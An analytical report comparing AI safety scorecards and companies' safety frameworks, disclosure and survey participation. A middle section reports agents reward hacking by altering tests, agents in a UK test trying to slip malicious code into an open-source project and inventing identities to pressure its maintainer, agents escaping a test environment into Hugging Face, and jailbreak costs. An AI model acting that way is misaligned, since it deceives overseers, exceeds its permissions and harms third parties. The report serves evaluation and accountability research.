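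On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to work on protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. This unilateral delay is evidence against reading version 3 as a sign that the company would never slow down alone. But holding back a release is a smaller step than pausing training, which version 2.2 required.

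### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a company's safeguards depend on what rivals do. Some companies could use theirs much more easily than others.

| Framework | What rivals' behaviour changes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable ones | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than that developer |
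| Anthropic version 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones and poses a serious risk | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind version 3.0 | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can justify releasing a model | Stelling and colleagues found no stated method for weighing this |
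| Meta, as of December 2025 | The threshold for stopping applies only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Meta stops development if a model reaches the threshold and it can't reduce the risk |
| Anthropic since February 2026 | Anthropic commits to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are equally careful | It still commits to a set of plans that don't depend on rivals |

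Meta's passage has a similar effect, although it doesn't mention rivals, because Meta's model is no longer unique once a competitor's model can do the same thing.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the five. OpenAI's announcement listed the conditions immediately after the permission, but Fortune (2025) reported that the permission still drew criticism. Anthropic's 2025 clause was looser because a forecast was enough to trigger it. If two companies had that clause, each could expect the other to cut corners, and both could lower their safeguards before either had done anything wrong.

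An invented example shows how standards could fall together. Three companies sell equally dangerous models, and their safeguards block 99%, 95% and 50% of attempts at misuse. A criminal turned away by the first company can go to the third, so the first company's safeguards prevent less harm than they otherwise would. The first company could argue that dropping to 60% would add little to the overall risk, and that it would still block more misuse than the third company. The second company could make the same argument.

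Each argument may be sound when the company makes it. But before the other two companies lowered their safeguards, the third could have removed most of the danger by fixing its model. Afterwards, that would not be enough, because criminals could use the other two weakened models. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's 2025 clause says when a company must restore its safeguards if the careless rival improves. Stelling and colleagues note that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves.

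### The case for flexible commitments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This argument is serious because if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers and staff, the world might be less safe, and the careful company would have less influence over what happens next.

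The strength of this argument depends on whether rivals would respond to the pause. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Amodei also writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. If Anthropic's example can lead rivals to adopt responsible practices, withdrawing a promise could also make it easier for them to withdraw theirs. Each company can also believe it is the careful one, so all of them could use the same argument to justify continuing.

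The companies have a stronger case when they say that they got some early promises wrong. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when language models were mostly chatbots. It originally required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but later decided that that level of ability didn't justify them. In that revision, Anthropic moved the threshold but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A poorly chosen threshold doesn't by itself justify dropping the promise to pause, because the company can correct the threshold instead.

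### More reporting, fewer promises to stop

Frameworks have also become stronger in some respects. Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances to have outsiders review it. The reviewers see nearly all of the report and publish their disagreements. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised only an outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures. In April 2026, Anthropic also let the trust that oversees it from outside the board request a review and approve the reviewers. Amodei writes that outside evaluators with access similar to employees' have since started working at the company.

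Companies have also widened the range of risks they cover. In December 2025, METR found that Meta's framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological risks, and by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with provisions on loss of control. But in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main framework, saying persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets new legal requirements, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

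Anthropic in particular has promised more reporting but weakened its commitments to stop. An overall score can hide this shift. Outside review could well prevent more harm than a pause commitment that a company would never have honoured. But it doesn't serve the same purpose in a race, because a company can publish a frank report about a dangerous model and still release it.

### How far to trust the stated reason

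A company that wants more freedom has an obvious motive to blame its rivals, so its explanation needs support from its behaviour. If competition is what stops a company from being more careful, it should welcome a law that holds it and its rivals to the same standard. Amodei's proposals for legislation fit Anthropic's explanation. The Future of Life Institute has told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their public policy positions into line with their stated commitments, which makes it harder to believe either company if it says that only its rivals hold it back. Still, a company might reasonably oppose a law that was badly written or did not apply to its foreign competitors.

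Anthropic still commits to delay when it is far ahead or when its rivals are equally careful, as one would expect if it were worried about losing ground to careless competitors. But these commitments are also easy to make, since a company in a close race may never have to act on them.

The timing of version 3 fits more than one explanation. Two weeks before releasing it, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the first of its two thresholds for automating AI research. The second threshold would have required security against hostile states, so Anthropic's old promises were closer to becoming expensive. A company might drop such promises because keeping them would let rivals overtake it, or because it didn't want to pay for them.

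Investors' reactions are also inconclusive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the November delay, which suggests that caution may hurt the companies less than they assume. But announcing that a model needs extra protection also advertises how powerful it is. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had relayed a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings.

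Competition may also have motivated changes that companies didn't explain. Google DeepMind gave no clear reason for its vaguer thresholds, but it introduced them in the same version as its competitor clause. xAI had just released a model that exceeded the company's draft thresholds, and keeping those thresholds could have meant holding back its next model while its rivals continued.

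## Do the scores measure safety, or only what companies disclose?

The scores depend heavily on disclosure, but not entirely. When outsiders test the models, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do well and xAI does badly, which roughly matches their grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The match is weaker for Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies. Disclosure is a bigger problem for judging whether a company has changed, because new laws make companies publish more even if their practices stay the same.

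### Silent companies and unkept promises

A company might spend three months attacking each new model before release and publish only one page about it. Anyone who grades documents will probably rank it below a company that publishes forty pages of promises and keeps about half of them.

The Future of Life Institute finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It also can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Stelling and colleagues accept that SaferAI's scores may underrate companies with strong practices and sparse documentation, and overrate companies that promise a lot and follow through poorly. They think outsiders can't tell these cases apart without an independent audit. They still consider it fair to give companies lower scores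 for not disclosing, because companies ought to publish the practices being scored.

FLI doesn't try to grade some practices because companies reveal too little about them. One is how much a company invests in protecting its model weights from theft. FLI looks instead at how companies assess whether their models can hack into other people's systems, but a company could do that very well and still protect its own weights poorly.

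xAI's release of Grok 4 without the promised model card, which it published a month later, could not lower its SaferAI score, because SaferAI grades only the framework.

FLI's reviewers can sometimes catch this kind of failure because they also see news reports and court cases. They judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They found similar gaps between policy and practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. But this only works when the failure becomes known outside the company, and journalists probably look harder at famous companies than at obscure ones.

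Disclosure can also lower a company's score. OpenAI was the only company to tell FLI how its outside testing relates to its own use of new models, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. FLI then listed this among the industry's failings. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they avoided the criticism by not disclosing their practices.

### Who answered FLI's survey

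FLI's survey is supposed to fill some of these gaps. Participation has changed in every edition since July 2025:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | No | No |
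| Mistral | – | – | No |
| Total | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

In its December 2025 press release, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". This makes sense only if it means that the total had reached five for the first time, because OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had already answered the survey in July, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined since then. FLI also writes that xAI failed to submit in 2026 "for the first time since the first edition", which is slightly unclear but most naturally means that xAI had answered all the earlier surveys.

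#### How much did silence cost xAI?

xAI's overall score fell by 0.52 points between December 2025 and July 2026. Some of that drop came from governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D), the two domains where survey answers probably matter most. Because FLI rounds down, a D can be anything from 1.0 to just under 1.3. Allowing for such ranges, the two falls together lowered the overall score by 0.17 to 0.43 points. So even if xAI's silence caused all of the decline in both domains, it would explain between a third and five-sixths of the overall drop.

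Missing survey answers may also have lowered xAI's scores in other domains, since 18 of the questions are about outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices. FLI's complaint that xAI lacks a meaningful safety team may partly reflect those missing answers, because xAI could easily have mentioned such a team in the survey if it has one.

Other companies' scores suggest that answering raises a score by less than xAI's fell. When Meta started answering in July 2026, its score rose by 0.22, while those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by an average of 0.04. Answering therefore added at most about 0.26 points, and some of Meta's gain must have come from its better framework and additional testing. When Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering in December 2025, their scores rose by 0.03 and 0.32. These are only three cases, and the companies changed in other ways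 too. But DeepSeek, which has never answered, lost even more than xAI in July 2026, so a score can fall that much without a change in participation.

A company's failure to answer a survey is weak evidence that its safety practices are poor. Anthropic didn't answer the July 2025 survey and still got the highest grade. A company with good answers has reason to give them, but it may stay silent because its lawyers are nervous or because it doesn't want to help an organisation that campaigns for stricter regulation.

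### Measuring disclosure and kept promises

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, openly measures disclosure and doesn't equate it with safety. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they reveal about their models, including training data, computing power and how people use the models.

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in its first edition, in October 2023, then 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. These averages are hard to compare because the method changed each time. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which tended to raise scores because companies could disclose things they had never published. In 2025 the researchers introduced new indicators and added companies including xAI, Alibaba and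 DeepSeek, and both changes could have lowered the average. The researchers still conclude that transparency has declined.

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's models are not among the most capable, so it may have less to lose by describing them. The leading developers scored in the middle. Competition could explain some of their secrecy, because details of training data and methods would help rivals. A drop in a transparency score might therefore be a sign of a race even if the company was testing its models as carefully as before.

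It is harder to measure whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as security testing and protecting model weights, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

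Those zeros mean only that eleven companies showed the public no evidence of keeping the promise. The companies may still have protected their models, since they have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and much of the work would be invisible from outside. FLI left the subject out, so the same lack of information lowers a company's score in this study but not in FLI's. Wang and colleagues recommend requiring companies that make public commitments to disclose, in a way that others can verify, how they are meeting them.

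The promise from the 2024 Seoul summit is the simplest to check, since a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). But a company can keep this promise with a very poor framework, and some that published one received low scores.

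Grading companies on their policies slightly predates the three main scorecards. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared six companies' policies with the government's list of good practices. Like SaferAI now, they could judge only what the companies had written down.

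### Laws that make companies publish more

Since then, publishing some of this information has become compulsory, which could raise companies' scores without making anyone safer. Suppose a company has had an internal safety committee since 2023 but has never mentioned it in public. If a law makes the company describe the committee in 2026, SaferAI might raise its score on the relevant criterion from 0% to 50%, even though the committee's work hasn't changed.

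California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law most likely to have this effect. Large developers must publish a framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far they involved outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. All of these requirements overlap with FLI's indicators.

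SB 53 would also help with two of the problems that scorecards face:

- It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. FLI has to take companies at their word, and this gives it slightly more reason to. But companies can black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, so a true report may still leave out what a reviewer most wants to know.
- A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons. SaferAI complained that companies often changed their promises without explanation. A required explanation might be self-serving, but at least outsiders could compare it with what the company does.

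New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Once both laws apply, the number of reported incidents could rise simply because companies have started reporting them.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice and build the largest models must send their safety frameworks to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, but don't always have to publish them in full. Mistral signed the code in 2025 and has no published framework, which is one reason FLI gave it an F for safety frameworks. If Mistral's models are large enough for the rule to apply and it has complied, officials may have a framework that FLI's reviewers have never seen, and the grade could understate how careful Mistral is.

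Signing the code is one of FLI's indicators, and Stelling and colleagues note that some of SaferAI's criteria resemble the code's provisions. A company that copied those provisions into its public framework would score better with both organisations.

So far, there is little sign that the laws have inflated the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) grades. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the original six companies' average grade for safety frameworks hardly changed between December 2025 and July 2026. Most of the rise since 2024 happened before July 2025, when SB 53 was not yet law and the EU was still finishing its code. Reviewers' rising expectations may have hidden the laws' effect, or longer documents that still lacked measurable thresholds and independent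 audits may not have impressed them.

### Are the Chinese companies unsafe or just quiet?

Missing disclosures are probably hardest to interpret for the Chinese companies. China requires firms that offer chatbots to the public to assess their safety and register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes a list of approved services but not the assessments, so a Chinese company can do a lot of compulsory testing that the public can't see. Reviewers can learn what the law requires from the summaries of Chinese rules in FLI's grading sheets, but not how well a particular company complies.

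The FLI index contains a rough test of how much this matters. The current harms domain depends less on disclosure than the other five, because it relies on benchmarks that outsiders run and on public reports of incidents. If silence is dragging a company's other grades down, it should do better in current harms than elsewhere. This table converts the July 2026 letters into numbers:

| Company | Current harms | Average of the other five domains | Difference |
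|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 1.7 | 0.34 | +1.36 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.7 | 0.48 | +1.22 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.14 | +0.56 |
| Anthropic | 2.7 | 2.52 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 1.94 | +0.06 |
| OpenAI | 2.0 | 2.12 | −0.12 |
| Mistral | 0.0 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Meta | 0.7 | 1.12 | −0.42 |
| xAI | 0.0 | 0.54 | −0.54 |

The three Chinese companies have the three largest positive differences, as one would expect if their other grades were low partly because they publish so little. But the differences could also have other causes. Western journalists and courts have documented many incidents at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and may have missed similar ones in China. Chinese law also requires some of the practices in this domain, such as labelling AI output.

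A direct test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model suggests the opposite. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that SaferAI tested the model on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. According to SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in these areas, so it was not too weak to do harm.

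Security researchers and biologists have legitimate reasons to ask such questions, so refusing all of them isn't ideal either. But a model that refuses nothing suggests that Z.ai's F for risk assessment reflects more than poor documentation. Z.ai's score of 0.81 on HELM Safety doesn't contradict this, because that benchmark mostly covers everyday harms such as harassment and fraud, while SaferAI's tasks required dangerous expertise.

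Chinese regulation may help explain why GLM-5.2 did so much worse on SaferAI's tasks. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says that China's rules focus on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Z.ai could follow them and still release the model as it is. The company also publishes the model's weights, so it can protect its own online service but can't stop someone from running the model elsewhere and removing its safeguards.

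### Tests that need no disclosure

Two nonprofits and a company have recently published tests that compare developers directly. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2; FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared safeguards; and Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published a tracker.

| Company | FLI score, July 2026 | Cost of reliably getting past the safeguards (FAR.AI, July 2026) | Runs in which the model cheated (Gray Swan, late 2026) |
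|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | More than $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | More than $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | $58 (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

#### FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of running the same attacks on four models and estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. A universal jailbreak is defined as a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. The researchers found none for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, and they estimate that an attacker using their tools would have to spend at least $14,000 to find one. For Grok 4.5,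 $58 was enough to cover every area they tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone.

These prices are useful for comparing models, but an expert might do better than the low-effort attacker FAR.AI assumed. The researchers also held back some attacks and stress that a model with no known universal jailbreak isn't certified as secure.

FLI gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same grades, a C+ for risk assessment and a C for current harms, yet the safeguards on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost at most about a fiftieth as much to defeat as OpenAI's. The risk assessment grade mostly reflects how well a company looks for dangers, and a company can test a model thoroughly but still protect it badly.

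FAR.AI also writes that every weakness it found has a known defence, and that other developers already use these defences. If so, Google DeepMind and xAI could have protected their models better without a scientific breakthrough. Race dynamics would predict too little spending on known defences, but a single round of tests can't show whether the two companies used to spend more.

#### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

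Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark covers reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. For example, an agent might alter a test so that its faulty code appears to pass. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured how often they cheated.

OpenAI and Anthropic agents took the first seven places for cheating least, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse still. InternetUA also cites an Anthropic study from August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

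Google DeepMind's results range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a single grade can't describe them all. A scorecard based on Gemini 4 Neon would make the company look fairly careful, while one based on Gemini 3.8 Flash would make it look worse than xAI. FLI partly avoids this problem by concentrating on each company's flagship model, but customers use the cheaper ones too.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once, however. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time against Astra and about 95% of the time against Neon. In practice attempts aren't independent, and a company may notice and block someone who keeps trying.

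Gray Swan has a commercial interest in AI security, and the tracker includes results for an Nvidia model fitted with Gray Swan's own product, Cygnet. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the results harder for others to check.

#### Good scores and dangerous models

The companies at the top of FLI's ranking look much worse in another set of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge in 122 runs with seven models. Xinhua's *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* reported in August 2026 that agents took 19 actions clearly outside the limits of the test, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer,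 who noticed and rejected the code.

The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off some of the companies' safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. Both companies objected that these conditions didn't reflect normal use, and the institute had no clear sign of similar behaviour outside its tests. But InternetUA also reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a security evaluation. By December, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark.

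These results show why a high safety grade shouldn't reassure people too much, since Anthropic may take more precautions than any rival and still have built the model that most needs them. They don't show that Anthropic is less careful than the companies whose models stayed within the limits, because a weaker model may behave well only because it can't do much harm.

Direct tests avoid the disclosure problem, and Gray Swan could eventually track companies over time by running the same private questions on each new model. But a change in the results would reflect the model's abilities and the state of research as well as the company's efforts. No test of a finished model can show whether managers overruled a warning, how well the company guards its weights or whether it would really pause.

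### What auditors with inside access could add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to nonpublic information. The proposal responds to a difficulty that scorecards also face, which is that companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential. Demanding more publication therefore can't solve the whole problem.

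The proposal defines four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks of the whole company, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. If the level were published, readers could judge how much to trust an auditor's approval. When they know only that a company has "passed an audit", they can't tell whether the auditors spent a week reading documents or a year inspecting systems.

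If a company's framework promises outside testing before every major release, SaferAI can check only whether the promise exists and how firm it is. An auditor could check the records of the last ten releases and might find that testers finished in time for six of them, or that they had three weeks for one model and four days for the next. Those records would also show safety erosion much more directly than a grade does. If testing time fell from 30 days to 10 over two years while the models became more capable, the decline would be visible whether or not FLI had changed its indicators.

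Such audits are still rare. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of their twelve companies 0% even for involving internal auditors. The outside testers that companies already use are not always independent, and the Future of Life Institute found that some are paid by the developers they test. A tester that depends on a few AI developers for most of its income has a reason to be lenient, though payment alone doesn't prove bias, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances.

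Audits would improve the scorecards only if auditors published comparable information about each company. If auditors reported only to the company's board, FLI and SaferAI would still have to grade whatever the company chose to disclose. An auditor could protect trade secrets and still publish a few figures every year, such as the number of days spent on testing and the share of promised tests that the company finished before releasing a model.

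## Do the scorecards agree with one another?

In mid-2025 all three scorecards ranked Anthropic first, but they disagreed about much of the order below it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI also disagreed about whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind had improved since 2024. That second disagreement matters more for detecting safety erosion. Because the scorecards share some of their evidence, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

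### The scores of July 2025

July 2025 is the best month for comparing the scorecards, because FLI and SaferAI published their scores on the same day and AI Lab Watch had updated its scores four days earlier. Each company's rank among these five is in brackets.

| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1) | 35% (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2) | 33% (2) | 17% (3) |
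| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3) | 20% (4) | 21% (2) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4) | 18% (5) | 3% (5) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5) | 22% (3) | 5% (4) |

The scales are too different to compare the scores directly, but the orders can be compared with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For FLI and SaferAI, the calculation goes like this:

1. Find the difference between each company's two ranks. It is 0 for Anthropic and OpenAI, 1 for Google DeepMind and xAI, and 2 for Meta.
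2. Square the differences and add them up: 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.
3. Multiply by 6 and divide by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of companies: 36 ÷ 120 = 0.3.
4. Subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.70.

The correlation is also 0.70 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and 0.80 between FLI and AI Lab Watch.

With only five companies, even fairly high correlations like these can't establish much. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those would have a correlation of at least 0.70 with FLI's order. A random ranking would therefore match FLI's order at least as closely as SaferAI's does about 12% of the time.

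The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. It would have been 0.90 if SaferAI had given Google DeepMind three more points, and 0.60 with three fewer. All of the agreement comes from the top two companies. Among the other three, the correlation between FLI and SaferAI is −0.5.

### Why SaferAI puts Meta above Google DeepMind

The clearest disagreement is about Meta and Google DeepMind. In their later paper, Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and note that AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They explain that SaferAI grades only the commitments in companies' frameworks, while the other two scorecards also count evidence such as published research and model cards. They say that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm) and more detailed ones on monitoring after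 release. Google DeepMind's, they say, relies more on discretionary wording. A Google DeepMind spokesperson made a similar point to TIME in July 2025, saying that the FLI and SaferAI reports didn't take all of the company's safety work into account.

If this explanation is right, Google DeepMind's lead on the other two scorecards should come from things that SaferAI doesn't grade, and it mostly does. In AI Lab Watch's category scores, the tests companies run account for 7.6 points of the 16-point gap, and safety research accounts for another 3.9.

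The Future of Life Institute's mid-2025 domain scores fit even better. Google DeepMind and Meta both got 1.5 for safety frameworks, so Google DeepMind's entire lead came from the other five domains. Almost half of the lead came from information sharing, where Google DeepMind got 3.0 and Meta got 1.0.

The details of the explanation are less well supported. FLI's report reprints SaferAI's scores as of 24 June 2025, when Meta led Google DeepMind by 26% to 22%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 69% and Google DeepMind 25%. Risk modelling made up a tenth of the total, so this difference added 4.4 points to Meta's lead, more than the whole lead. But on monitoring, Meta scored 26% and Google DeepMind 27%. Google DeepMind later cut its passage on post-release monitoring, so that part of the explanation may be true only of its newer framework.

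Meta's lead over Google DeepMind also depends on how SaferAI weights the four dimensions. In the later paper, Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, and Meta scores higher on the other three. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, both companies would score about 21%.

One of FLI's reviewers in July 2025 gave more weight to risk treatment and governance, reasoning that understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. Counting only those two dimensions in SaferAI's June scores would put xAI at 20.5%, Google DeepMind at 19.5% and Meta at 17%, which reverses SaferAI's order for the three.

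SaferAI is therefore right that the large gap on AI Lab Watch comes mostly from grading different things. But Meta's one-point lead on SaferAI's scorecard is too small to show that Meta has the better framework.

### Do they agree about who improved?

The scorecards disagree more about whether each company is improving than about how the companies rank. This matters because a scorecard with odd rankings could still detect erosion if it reliably showed which way each company was moving. Between late 2024 and July 2025, FLI's scores rose for all five companies. TIME reported that over roughly the same period, SaferAI's scores rose from 0% to 18% for xAI and from 14% to 22% for Meta, but fell for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

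Both organisations had changed their methods, and SaferAI told TIME that this accounted for some of the differences. But their ratings of safety frameworks also moved in opposite directions. In the first edition, FLI's panel gave Anthropic a D+ and Google DeepMind a D- for safety frameworks, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. By July 2025 those grades had risen to a C and a D+.

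Anthropic's ratings are especially hard to reconcile. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Anthropic's score fell partly because it had weakened its commitments on insider threats just before releasing its Claude 4 models, which he called "very bad process". FLI's reviewers graded the same version of Anthropic's policy but gave it a higher grade than the 2024 panel had. They may have thought other parts of the policy made up for the change, or been more lenient than the earlier panel.

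The scorecards also diverged in the second half of 2025, after Google DeepMind replaced its framework. SaferAI's overall score for the company stayed the same, although SaferAI found a few weakened promises that could be read as erosion. The Future of Life Institute raised Google DeepMind's grade for safety frameworks from a D+ to a C+.

AI Lab Watch can't settle the matter, because Stein-Perlman redid its content from scratch in 2025.

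### How much evidence do they share?

Agreement between two graders is more convincing if they worked separately. Suppose a SaferAI researcher overlooks a paragraph in which a company promises outside audits. If FLI's reviewers rely on SaferAI's collection of quotations, they may miss the paragraph too. Both would then give the company a low grade, and the second grade would seem to confirm the first.

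The Future of Life Institute (FLI) relies on SaferAI's work. In July 2025, its grading sheet for safety frameworks consisted largely of SaferAI's analysis, including its percentage scores, so reviewers could see SaferAI's judgment before choosing a letter grade. For the July 2026 edition, FLI used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left "all scoring" to its own reviewers, which suggests that it may have stopped showing them SaferAI's scores. That would be an improvement, since people who see a score before choosing their own tend to stay close to it.

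FLI also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research in its existential safety domain. Since Stein-Perlman stopped updating the list, FLI has added newer research and companies that he hadn't covered. SaferAI uses AI Lab Watch too. For example, Stelling and colleagues cite it on the hacking ability of xAI's Grok 4.

FLI's direct borrowing from SaferAI doesn't explain why their rankings are similar. Without the safety frameworks domain, FLI's July 2025 scores average 2.74 for Anthropic, 2.11 for OpenAI, 1.81 for Google DeepMind, 1.18 for xAI and 0.97 for Meta. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is still 0.70.

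The larger problem is that all three scorecards depend on what the companies publish, so a fourth based on the same documents wouldn't help much.

### How much do FLI's reviewers disagree?

The lower the inter-rater reliability (agreement between graders who see the same evidence), the more a score depends on who sits on the panel. FLI publishes neither the individual grades nor any measure of their spread, so outsiders cannot calculate the reliability of its scores.

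An invented example shows why the spread matters. Two panels of seven reviewers grade the same company in one domain:

| Panel | Grades | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | C+, C, C, C, C, C, C | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| Divided | B, B-, C+, C, C, D+, D | 2.04 | 0.27 |

The standard error roughly measures how far the average grade might be from the average that a very large panel of similar experts would give. It is the standard deviation of the grades divided by the square root of the number of reviewers. Both panels would produce a published grade of C, but if seven equally qualified people replaced the divided panel, the new average could easily differ by 0.4.

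Replacing a single reviewer can also change the grade. If the reviewer who gave a D on the divided panel were replaced by one who gave a B, the average would rise to 2.33, a C+.

#### What the decimals give away

The decimals in FLI's July 2025 report suggest that real panels have been smaller than seven, and sometimes divided. In four of the six domains (risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance), all the scores are multiples of 0.05. The average of two letter grades is always a multiple of 0.05, but averages of three or four grades often aren't, so probably only two of the six reviewers graded each of these domains.

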